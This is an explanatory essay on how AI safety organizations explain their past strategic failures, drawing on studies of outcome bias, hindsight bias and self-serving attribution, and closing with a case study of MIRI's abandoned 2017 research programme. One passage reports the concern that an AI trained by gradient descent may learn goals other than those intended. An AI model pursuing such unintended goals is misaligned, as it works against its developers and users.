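# How AI safety organizations explain their own past strategic mistakes

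## Bad decisions, bad luck, and why they are hard to tell apart

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Several organizations that do or fund this work have published self-assessments, which explain how their own past decisions turned out and why. Some of these are essays or annual letters, and a few organizations keep a mistakes page, a web page listing errors they admit to. When a plan has failed, whoever writes the self-assessment has to decide whether the people behind the plan chose badly, or chose reasonably and had bad luck. The difference is hard to establish even from inside the organization, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust or fund the same people again.

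### The organizations and their funders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, spent much of its history on alignment research, meaning work to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It now has a communications team and a governance team, both working to stop the race to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people (MIRI, 2025). Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, does applied alignment research. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. The Centre for Effective Altruism builds and supports the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors, with AI safety among its causes. Anthropic is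 a company that develops and sells the Claude series of AI models.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been a major funder of the other four nonprofits. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Coefficient Giving (2025) put the total it had helped them give at over $4 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that the organization had received about £45 million by January 2026, over £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving. Redwood had received more than $9.4 million from the funder by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*. Open Philanthropy then recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months and later made a grant of $5.3 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism was long part of Effective Ventures, a federation of charities for which the funder recommended $11.4 million in 2022, according to Longterm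 Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*. MIRI's funding is more varied. Open Philanthropy is the largest recent supporter in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, with $15.9 million, but an anonymous cryptocurrency investor ranks above it in the all-time list in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

These ties can affect candour. A nonprofit that admits to poor judgment, rather than reporting bad luck, gives its main funder a reason to cut its grant next year, though a funder who prizes honesty may reward the admission. Coefficient Giving also has donors to persuade. In 2024 it directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation), and it is looking for more such donors. Anthropic has to consider its customers and investors. MIRI is probably freer to be candid than it was. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*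 (2026), new gifts and a successful fundraiser had roughly tripled its reserves, though $10 million of the new money came from Moskovitz, whose fortune also backs Coefficient Giving.

### Decisions and results

A good decision made under uncertainty can still turn out badly. Since the decision and its result can each be good or bad, there are four possible cases.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
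| **Good decision** | Earned success | Bad luck |
| **Bad decision** | Undeserved success | Earned failure |

An ex ante mistake is a decision that was wrong given what the people making it could have known at the time, however it turned out. The term covers the whole bottom row of the table. Bad luck covers only the top right cell, where a decision was reasonable given what those people could have known but had a bad result. "Could have known" is a stricter test than "knew". A funder who never calls a grantee's former employer, and later learns of a fraud there that one call would have uncovered, cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

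The reckless decisions that happened to work, in the bottom left cell, are the easiest to overlook, because an organization looking for its mistakes will usually start from its failures. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) noted in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that governments likewise seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

### Two biases in judging the past

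Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by the information and reasoning behind it. But a bad result can also be evidence of a bad decision. If a surgeon's patient dies, an observer may reasonably suspect that the surgeon overlooked something. To rule out this kind of inference, Baron and Hershey told their subjects everything the decision maker knew, including the exact odds, and varied only the result.

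In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would probably add five years to his life, but it kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

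A second experiment with 41 subjects found the same pattern. It also tested whether a bad result simply draws attention to the arguments against a decision, but this explained at most part of the effect. The third experiment used money, so that nobody could suspect hidden medical knowledge played a role. Forty subjects judged a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although a fair roulette wheel determined the outcome. In the fourth, subjects also predicted how competent a physician would be in future, and the result of a single decision affected that prediction too.

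The fifth experiment is the most troubling for anyone who rates organizations by their record, because students rewarded the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose card decks for them, with $20 at stake on each red card. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is a poor one. Yet of the students whose classmate won, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. Of those whose classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

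Samples this small are a reason for doubt, but the central result has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike in the original study, most participants thought that results *should* count, and only 44 said they should not. Decision analysts consider the distinction in the table above elementary, but an organization that relies on it in public is addressing many readers who do not accept it.

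Hindsight bias is a separate error about probability, in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the British war against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students weren't told the outcome, while others were told, often falsely, that a particular one of the four had happened. English-speaking students who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

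Asking people to ignore what they knew barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it, but their answers were still inflated by an average of 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students estimated how others who did not know the ending had answered, and those told an ending overestimated by 8.7 points. A further study comes closest to the position of an organization looking back. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, subjects estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

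Replications of the 1975 design have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. These mixed results are a reason to distrust the exact figures for neutral stories about strangers. The evidence for the bias itself is much broader. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it, in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes.

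The two biases can make a self-assessment too harsh. A director who now thinks a project's collapse was obviously coming may confess to an error that nobody could have avoided. However, Baron and Hershey did not test people judging their own decisions. People also tend to credit themselves for good results and blame circumstances for bad ones, and this self-serving attribution can make a self-assessment too lenient.

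### How much a failure can show

Setting psychology aside, suppose an observer reasons perfectly. How much should a failure count? Suppose good judges pick projects that succeed 20% of the time, and poor judges pick projects that succeed 5% of the time. The observer starts at even odds on which kind of judge runs an organization, and treats the projects as independent. After *n* failures and no successes, Bayes' rule gives

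P(good judge) = 0.80ⁿ / (0.80ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ)

| Failures in a row | Chance that the judge is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 15% |

One failure barely changes the chance that an organization has good judgment, because good judges fail nearly as often as poor ones. It takes 18 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and few organizations make 18 large bets. A research institute may commit to two or three programmes in a decade, and a good judge who makes three such bets will fail at all of them about half the time (0.80³ is 51%). So an organization that makes a few large bets can nearly always blame bad luck, and nobody can disprove that from the results alone.

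An observer's initial confidence matters as well. If two people reason correctly from the same ten failures, a supporter who began 80% confident in the judge will still be at 42%, while a sceptic who began at 20% will be at 4%.

Assuming that projects succeed or fail independently overstates how much an observer can learn from their results. Three projects that rest on the same belief about how AI will develop are closer to one bet than to three, so their joint failure is weaker evidence of bad decisions than three independent failures would be.

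A success is more informative than a failure here, but only because poor judges rarely succeed. If good judges succeed 20% of the time and poor judges 5%, one success raises the chance of good judgment from 50% to 80%. If the whole field was growing, so that even poor judges would have succeeded 15% of the time, the same success raises it only to 57%. With the original 5% rate, one success in ten tries lowers the chance from 50% to 46%, about the same as a single failure would.

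A single failure is weak evidence of bad management only if the bet was a long shot. For a task that good managers complete 90% of the time and poor ones 50%, such as filing accounts on time, one failure lowers the chance that the manager is good from 50% to 17%. How an organization describes what it was attempting therefore affects how much a failure counts against it. A funder that practises hits-based giving, in which most grants may fail because a few large successes can make up for the rest, has described nearly every grant as a long shot in advance. That description may be accurate, but it also means that hardly any single failure can count against the funder.

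### What outsiders cannot see

The calculation assumed that everyone can tell a success from a failure. Often they cannot, because judging a decision's effect means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened had the decision been different. Baron and Hershey could show their subjects the result of the option they had turned down in a gamble, but remarked that in medicine this result is usually unknown. The same is true of strategy. Coefficient Giving writes that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". MIRI had existed for 15 years by then, and the claim depends on how fast the field would have grown without Coefficient Giving's money, which nobody can observe.

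Bad decisions and bad luck are even harder to tell apart in work against rare catastrophes, since success would consist of something not happening. Coefficient Giving says that when the goal is, say, to lower the probability of a bioterrorist catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating and relies more on qualitative comparison. It also says that philanthropy has "poor feedback loops". Nothing forces a foundation to stop the way continued losses eventually force a company to close.

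The remaining obstacle is that the organization holds most of the evidence about what it knew. Whether a decision was an ex ante mistake depends on the memos, forecasts and warnings its staff had at the time, and outsiders rarely see those. Interested parties have often reviewed what does get published. When Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million for MIRI, MIRI's staff reviewed the public page about the grant before it appeared. Open Philanthropy had set the amount by pooling a committee's judgments, so outsiders have no single line of reasoning to test. Where no written record survives, the organization has to rely on memory, which the Nixon study gives reason to doubt even in people with nothing to gain.

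In Baron and Hershey's analysis, judging a decision by its result is an error when the observer already knows everything the decision maker knew. When the observer knows little, a bad result is legitimate evidence of a bad decision, and they thought results especially useful where decision makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. A donor who has seen none of an organization's internal reasoning can therefore rate it somewhat lower after a failed programme without committing outcome bias. An organization that blames bad luck can respond by publishing what its staff wrote before the result came in.

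## What research shows about how organizations explain failure

Psychologists have measured self-serving attribution in individuals for decades, and accounting researchers have looked for it in what companies tell their shareholders. These studies suggest what to look for in a self-assessment, though they aren't about AI safety organizations or even nonprofits. They also give a reason to be cautious about confessions, because admitting a mistake can benefit the writer.

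### Individuals

Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 503 effect sizes from 266 studies of self-serving attribution to test whether people give more internal, stable and global explanations for good events than for bad ones. A student who puts a good exam mark down to being clever has named a cause that lies within the student, lasts, and will help in other exams too. The same student might put a bad mark down to a noisy room. According to an honours thesis by Coalson, the average difference was 0.96 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.02), which is a large effect. If explanations of both kinds follow a bell curve, the average explanation of a good event is more self-crediting than about 83% of explanations of bad events.

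People may really be responsible for their successes but not their failures, so many experiments rule this out by inventing the result. As *Immune to Situation* describes, researchers give participants a task that supposedly measures some unfamiliar ability, then tell them at random that they succeeded or failed. The two groups performed equally well on average, so any difference in their explanations must come from the feedback. The unfamiliar task makes false feedback believable, but it also leaves participants with no objective way to work out what caused their result. Organizations often have much the same problem when they look back on a ten-year research programme.

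### Companies

In 1983, Bettman and Weitz found that companies' letters to shareholders were more likely to give outside causes for bad results than for good ones. Gong, Hao and Wang (2024) recount in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?* that another 1983 study, by Staw, McKechnie and Puffer, also found self-serving explanations, and evidence that these could arise when managers wanted to influence investors' expectations or had shares of their own to trade. In *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, Tsang (2002) repeated Bettman and Weitz's study on 208 annual reports from Singapore and found the same basic pattern.

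Gong and colleagues used software to test the pattern on a much larger sample of 38,889 annual reports from 5,346 US firms between 1996 and 2019. They counted how often a causal phrase such as "due to" appeared in or next to a sentence that mentioned the economy or the industry. The average was 4.8 times per 1,000 sentences, and the count was lower by about one, or a fifth of the average, in years when a firm's return on assets rose. Their model compared each firm with itself in other years, so a permanent habit of blaming the economy cannot explain the difference.

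Some of that blame is presumably fair, since recessions hurt companies. Gong and colleagues tried to separate the fair part by predicting how often each firm should mention outside causes, given how closely its revenue had followed the economy and its industry. They called the predicted part "credible" and the remainder "strategic". Both parts shrank when results improved, but about three quarters of the change was in the remainder. "Strategic" is probably too strong a word for the remainder, because the model explained only about 10% of the variation on average, and the remainder also contains noise and any bad luck that past revenue could not predict, such as a factory fire.

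Grammar is an even less reliable guide. A manager who says "the forecast was revised" avoids saying who revised it. In *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted such passive sentences in 105,642 US earnings calls, where managers answer analysts' questions about recent results. Passive sentences made up 7.2% of the total at the companies that did worst against analysts' forecasts and 6.1% at those in the middle, but the share was also higher, at 6.7%, at the companies that did best. Passive sentences also became more common in recessions, when managers may just be describing what happened to their firms.

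*Internal Credit and External Blame*, a 2026 study, used a fine-tuned language model to classify managers' answers about operations in calls with analysts. Managers credited their own actions for good results and blamed suppliers or the wider economy for bad ones. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for analysts' leading questions.

All these studies cover only the failures that companies chose to discuss. *Attribution Locus and the Timeliness of Long-lived Asset Write-downs* (2025) cites evidence from Schloetzer and colleagues that firms are less likely to disclose a bad event when outsiders would probably blame them for it. The published explanations may understate how self-serving companies are, because the most embarrassing failures are the most likely to be missing.

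### Motive or information

Managers could produce this pattern even if they had no wish to look good. They know their own plans better than they know outside events, and they usually expect those plans to work. So when a plan succeeds, they credit the plan, and when it fails, they assume something unexpected happened and look for it outside the company. Researchers call this the informational explanation. The motivational explanation is that people slant their accounts, perhaps without noticing, to protect their self-esteem or reputation.

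Studies of company letters have not settled which explanation is right. According to Tsang, Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly favour either one, while the Singapore reports fitted the informational explanation better. Laboratory evidence leans towards motive. In *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, Campbell and Sedikides (1999) combined experiments that varied 14 factors, including how important the task was and whether participants had chosen it. The bias was larger when failure threatened a person's self-image more. It is hard to explain why threat would matter so much if people only lacked information, although they may also expect to succeed at tasks they care about.

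Schloetzer and colleagues' finding about disclosure is the hardest to reconcile with the informational explanation. Managers must know about a bad event to decide to withhold it, so if they stay silent mainly when outsiders would blame them, ignorance doesn't explain their silence.

Managers can also benefit from excuses. In the 12,803 cases where Gong and colleagues had data on chief executives' cash pay, pay depended less on performance when "strategic" blame increased. They found no significant effect for "credible" blame, but that estimate was larger and very imprecise, so the results don't show that boards reward only the bad excuses. *Executives Blaming External Factors and Market Reactions* reports that blaming the economy or the industry also made executives' departures depend less on their performance. Yet sentences that placed this blame predicted lower share returns and disappointing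 earnings in later quarters. None of this proves that executives intended to mislead anyone.

A 1984 study by Salancik and Meindl complicates both explanations. They compared 18 years of annual reports from firms with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable firms claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more often than managers of the stable ones, and seemed reluctant to blame events outside their control. Simple self-serving attribution would not produce this pattern. Salancik and Meindl argued that these managers lacked real control over their results and were trying to appear to have it. If they were right, a firm that accepts blame can be managing impressions as much as one that blames the economy.

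### Why admitting fault can pay

The best-known evidence comes from *Mea Culpa* (2004), in which the psychologist Fiona Lee and her colleagues Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens studied 21 years of shareholder letters from 14 companies that made drugs, food and drink, or industrial equipment. On average, the companies' explanations were self-serving, as individuals' are. But companies that blamed bad results on themselves, such as on managers' poor decisions, had higher share prices a year later than those that blamed uncontrollable outside causes, such as a sluggish economy. According to Business Journal Daily's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*, a hypothetical investor who picked the five companies that blamed themselves most would have earned an adjusted return 14% to 19% higher than one who picked the five that blamed outside causes most. Lee's explanation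 was that companies appear more in control when they claim responsibility.

Fourteen companies is a small sample, and the share prices alone cannot confirm that explanation. A company that blames its own poor decisions may have found a problem that is easier to fix than a recession, or may have already started fixing it. Its managers may also feel safe admitting fault because they can see a recovery coming. In any of these cases, the share price could rise even if no investor read the letter. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this with an experiment described in Aerossurance's *Psychology of Responsibility*. Participants read one of two versions of a fictitious company's annual report. They thought better of the company when its managers took responsibility for being unprepared for a worsening market than when the managers blamed changes in the law.

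In *Investor Reactions to Management Earnings Guidance Attributions*, Chen, Han and Tan ran a tighter test with 119 finance students in Hong Kong. The students read about a fictional semiconductor company that analysts expected to earn 20 cents a share in the coming quarter. In the bad-news versions, the company forecast about 17 cents. Some students read that the shortfall was largely due to the company's own new marketing strategy, and others that it was largely due to a competitor's successful marketing. Both versions mentioned both causes, so only the emphasis differed.

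| Explanation for the bad news | Students' average earnings estimate |
|---|---|
| Mostly the company's own strategy | 18.9 cents |
| None | 18.1 cents |
| Mostly the competitor | 17.2 cents |

Students also rated the self-blaming managers as more trustworthy, at 5.4 out of 10 against 4.5. When the news was good, the explanation made no significant difference. The groups were small. A third of the students given bad news later answered incorrectly when asked whether the company's forecast was below the analysts', but excluding them did not change the results.

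Chen and colleagues' second experiment, with online participants, is the most relevant to AI safety organizations because it separated whether a cause lies inside the company from whether managers can control the outcome, which usually go together. When managers blamed a cause inside the company, participants estimated higher earnings if the managers could control the outcome than if they could not. When the cause was external, control made no difference. Participants who read about a controllable internal problem found the managers more credible and thought the company had better prospects.

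So an admission seems to help most when the organization can fix the fault. A research institute that says it skipped an outside review and will commission one next time gives funders a reason to expect better results. It gives them much less reason if it says that the problem was too hard for anyone, or that it made a sensible bet and lost, even if that is true. Funders may be right to respond this way, since a fixable fault is better news about the future. But their response gives organizations an incentive to describe their failures as fixable whether they are or not.

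Two larger studies of real companies found similar results, though neither can show that the admissions caused the benefit. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs need to show more humility when results are poor* (2023) describes an analysis of more than 35,000 earnings calls, which found that analysts made higher forecasts for companies whose chief executives gave internal reasons for bad results. An experiment with 307 financial analysts found the same. The researchers measured internal reasons partly by counting words such as "my" and "our", which is crude. *Poor Performance and the Value of Corporate Honesty (Digest Summary)* (Sanders, 2016) summarises a study of 150 press releases in which companies explained poor performance. Companies that blamed themselves later improved their profit margins and earnings growth compared with those that blamed others. They also tended to describe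 the problem in more detail.

About two thirds of the companies in that sample blamed others, which is puzzling if admitting fault benefits a company. Sanders mentions fear of lawsuits as one reason. Another may be that an admission mainly benefits the company, while the executive who makes it risks losing a bonus or a job.

Candour does not always benefit the company. Blaming outside events can work if readers find the explanation believable. In an experiment that the accounting researcher Molly Mercer described to Emory University (2004), participants read that an earthquake had caused a company's bad results. Their predictions were less harsh when the epicentre was next to the company's stores, but the excuse could backfire when it was far away. *Internal Credit and External Blame* found that companies with a stronger habit of crediting themselves and blaming others received more positive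 responses from the market and the media. Accepting responsibility may also do little when the failure is serious. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Elliott and colleagues on companies that had to correct their published earnings. When participants read the announcement as text, whether the chief executive accepted or denied responsibility made no significant difference to their trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that the severity of the news may have masked the effect.

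### Predictions for AI safety organizations

AI safety nonprofits have no share price, and no securities regulator requires them to explain their results. Their funders and staff may also value candour more than the average investor does. But like company executives, nonprofit leaders depend on people who know less than they do about what went wrong, and they can lose money or their jobs. If self-interest affects their self-assessments, four patterns should appear.

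| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Organizations credit their successes to foresight. | They credit luck or other people, or say the success would probably have happened without them. |
| They put failures down to circumstances, or to faults in process that they can fix. | They blame the judgment of people who are still in charge, and have no easy remedy to offer. |
| They admit small errors more readily than large ones. | Large errors that outsiders already know about appear as reliably as small ones. |
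| They judge departed leaders and abandoned plans more harshly than current ones. | They are as hard on current leaders and plans when the evidence is equally strong. |

The prediction about successes has the most direct support, from both laboratory studies and company reports. Modesty also seems to bring little reward. The study of 35,000 earnings calls found no evidence that analysts raised their forecasts when chief executives credited good results to outside causes. But *Be careful what you wish for* found that when chief executives had taken credit for good performance, analysts were readier to blame their strategies for later bad performance, and that this blame made dismissal more likely. An organization that expects many years of scrutiny may therefore be more modest than the prediction implies, out of self-interest.

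If a theory predicts that organizations will attribute failures to either outside causes or fixable internal ones, nearly any explanation they write will fit it. The exception is an admission with no obvious benefit to the writer, such as "our director has poor judgment about which research is promising, and we don't know how to improve it". One such admission about a person who still holds the job would be stronger evidence of candour than a dozen apologies for slow replies to email. Blaming bad luck isn't always self-serving, because it can make the writer seem less in control.

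To test whether organizations prefer to admit small errors, researchers can start from large errors already known from other sources, such as press reports, former staff or regulators, and check whether the organization's own account includes them and how soon. This is a better test than counting entries on a mistakes page, because most organizations make far more small errors than large ones, so even an honest list would be mostly small ones. However, admitting an error is easier once it is public, so an organization could pass this test while still hiding errors that are not yet public.

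No study discussed here directly tests the prediction about departed leaders, which follows from the benefits of admitting fault. Someone who criticizes a predecessor loses nothing and gets credit for admitting an internal, fixable problem, and the predecessor's departure already counts as the fix. But boards sometimes remove leaders because they did badly, and organizations abandon plans because they failed, so some extra harshness is deserved. The comparison is most informative when a current leader took part in the same decision, or when the organization has kept one plan and dropped another that rested on the same assumptions.

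Some of these patterns are better evidence of motive than others. A sincere writer who knew more about internal plans than about outside events would also credit successes to foresight and blame failures on circumstances. Such a writer might also be harder on a predecessor, whose reasons are less familiar. But leaders usually know more about their large errors than their small ones, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain why an account omits a large one. Legal advice or a confidentiality agreement could still explain the omission, though an organization under such a restriction can usually say that there is something it cannot discuss.

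## MIRI on its failed research programme and its founding plan

MIRI has given up on two large plans to make advanced AI safe by technical means. One was a mostly secret research programme that it began in 2017 and described three years later as having "largely failed". The other, from its early years, was to build the first safe superintelligence itself. MIRI's leaders discussed the failure of the 2017 programme in a few candid paragraphs but left its cause open. They have written much less about why they dropped the earlier plan, and critics have made most of the arguments about whether it was a mistake.

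### What the 2017 programme attempted

Engineers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, in which a computer makes many small adjustments to a system's internal numbers until the system does well at a task. The engineers choose the task but don't design the reasoning the system ends up with, and they often can't follow it. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a general AI built this way would be too opaque to align in practice, and that it might learn goals other than the ones its makers trained it towards. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control.

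MIRI had announced in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that it was starting to explore new research directions, and Soares's update a year later gave a broad outline. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and align from the start. The alternative would have to work on a similarly broad range of problems to machine learning, though MIRI wasn't trying to beat machine learning on speed or cost. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and built software to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had put into code. The ideas came from Soares, the researcher Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work about three years earlier.

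The research's immediate goal was "deconfusion", MIRI's word for becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example was logical induction, an earlier MIRI method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. He cared less about the algorithm than about the researchers' new understanding of something that had baffled them a few years before.

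Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a researcher has become less confused. Soares conceded that the evidence for MIRI's progress was mostly abstract argument, only weakly supported by working demonstrations. He said MIRI had its own models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not list the feats, so outsiders could not later count how many MIRI had achieved.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

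In the 2018 update, Soares was modest about whether the programme would ultimately succeed. He called it "blue sky" research, said that many ways of attempting it were foolish or doomed, and claimed only that MIRI's approach had "a shot". He was much more confident about how the work was going. He said that nobody involved expected the research to fail soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem.

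In May 2019, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 a great year in which research had "continued apace". The first public sign of trouble came that December, in an appeal to donors for $1 million (MIRI 2019). In it, Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results. But he also had "a sense of steady progress", because he felt less confused each week, and he expected exciting results reasonably soon. MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

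A year later, in a statement by MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because he thought the work was moving too slowly to be finished before other people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can do. MIRI had not discovered that the approach could never work. Some of the staff on the project left, some moved to other experiments, and others stayed to try to rescue it.

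Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote the rest of that statement, in which he reminded readers of what MIRI had said a year earlier. He mentioned the "steady progress" and the disappointment but left out Soares's prediction of better results before long, which was the part that had turned out to be wrong. MIRI also softened its wording for some readers, telling subscribers to its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling the work back, although it used the blunter phrase elsewhere that month.

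Feeling less confused is a poor measure of progress, since a researcher can feel it every week while pursuing an approach that will fail. Soares openly told donors in 2019 that the feeling had not yet produced the results he wanted. But MIRI was still planning to expand because of it, and never said what lack of results, by what date, would make it stop.

### Three possible causes

Soares wrote that he did not know whether the programme failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was inherently difficult, or because the theory behind it was flawed.

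Poor execution is the easiest of these to admit, because readers of company reports forgave internal, fixable faults most readily. Soares gave no example. MIRI may have hired the wrong engineers, run experiments in the wrong order, or built too much software before testing the ideas. Some of these would be ex ante mistakes, and others would be reasonable choices that didn't work out. The staff who stayed to rescue the project hoped to find such failures, so MIRI presumably had not identified them yet.

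MIRI blames the difficulty of the problem, but that is bad luck only if MIRI could not have known how hard the problem was, or if the attempt was worth making anyway. MIRI knew a good deal about the difficulty. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and similar methods, with a very different architecture from anything designed for safety. MIRI had therefore known for years that it was looking for a harder route while everyone else took the easier one. Soares himself referred in 2020 to the "obvious difficulties". His best defence is that the stakes were so high that even a small chance of success was worth several years of work. That is hard to judge without knowing how small the chance was, and "a shot" could mean 1% or 30%.

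A flawed theory would be the most awkward explanation, because the theory came partly from Soares and Yudkowsky, who were still leading MIRI's research, and because picking the wrong idea has no simple remedy. Soares did name this explanation, which is more than most company managers do in the studies of shareholder letters. But he raised it only as a possibility, and Bourgon added that many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, so their account gives more weight to the other two, less embarrassing explanations. Even a wrong theory can be a reasonable bet, since researchers often find the flaw only when they try to build something. The question is whether a cheaper test could have exposed the flaw before MIRI doubled the size of its research team.

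Outsiders can judge MIRI's decision to keep growing more easily than any of Soares's three causes, because the reasoning is public. In December 2019, MIRI's leaders knew that results were disappointing but still planned to hire about ten more people, arguing that more staff would speed up the work. That is a plausible reason to hire if the work is sound but slow, but a bad one if the theory is wrong, which Soares could not rule out a year later. He did not discuss the expansion when he explained the failure.

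### Unchanged pessimism about other approaches

Bourgon also wrote that the failure had not made MIRI's leaders less pessimistic about other groups' approaches to alignment, and that MIRI's next projects would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere. This can look stubborn, since an organization that has just misjudged its own research might be expected to doubt its judgment of everyone else's.

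Whether MIRI can consistently hold a low opinion of its rivals depends on why its own programme failed. If alignment is very hard, MIRI's failure is bad news for other groups too. If MIRI executed a good idea badly, its failure is little evidence about how other groups will do. But if its theory was wrong, MIRI should be less sure of its other opinions about alignment, including its opinion of its rivals.

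The effect may also be small. Suppose that MIRI's leaders give a rival approach a 2% chance of working, while the researchers pursuing it give it 20%. An observer who can't tell which group has better judgment would average the two and estimate 11%. In the earlier example of good and poor judges of long shots, one failure lowered the chance that a judge was good from 50% to 46%. The same drop in confidence in MIRI's leaders would raise the observer's estimate for the rival approach only to about 12%. If the 2017 programme really was a long shot, MIRI's leaders were right not to change their minds much.

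Soares's failed prediction that exciting results would come before long should count for more, because it was not a long shot. If good judges get such predictions right 60% of the time and poor judges 20%, one miss lowers the chance of good judgment from 50% to 33%. The observer's estimate for the rival approach then rises to 14%. MIRI's leaders could reply that their failure was also evidence that alignment is hard, which would push the estimate back down. These effects might roughly cancel out, so MIRI's position is defensible. But with "hasn't reduced our pessimism", its leaders reported what they believed without showing how they had weighed the evidence that their judgment was worse than they had thought.

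MIRI's case for funding also weakened when it became more pessimistic about its own work while remaining just as pessimistic about everyone else's. Before that, it could tell donors that it had a better idea than its rivals.

### Money and secrecy

In December 2020, MIRI expected its spending for the year to be slightly more than $7.4 million. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from other donors, so more than two thirds of this funding came from Open Philanthropy. MIRI gave no separate figure for the failed programme, which Bourgon called MIRI's largest focus of the last few years.

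MIRI did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. Bourgon said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid. This was honourable, but MIRI could also afford to wait, because it had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges, or roughly two years of spending. The more hopeful account of December 2019 had appeared in a fundraising appeal. MIRI may be franker when it doesn't need donations, but it is just as plausible that its leaders learned more during 2020, and Soares had volunteered his disappointment even in the 2019 appeal.

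The best evidence of MIRI's candour is that it admitted a large error that almost nobody outside the organization could have discovered. A self-interested organization would be expected to hide such an error. A less honest leadership could have reported another year of steady progress, though departing staff might eventually have contradicted this.

The same secrecy prevents anyone from checking the explanation. In 2018, MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results stayed inside the organization unless someone specifically decided to release them. Its main worry was that insights about alignment might help other people build more powerful AI. Soares used two comparisons to explain why this was hard to predict. MIRI's discoveries might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a computer's calculations and makes results more reliable without making computers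 faster. In that case, MIRI should publish them widely. But they might be more like probability theory, which was central to discovering the methods that recognize cats in photographs, though it can't do so by itself.

Soares also gave more everyday reasons. MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where they didn't have to consider whether an idea was safe to share. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders got much from them.

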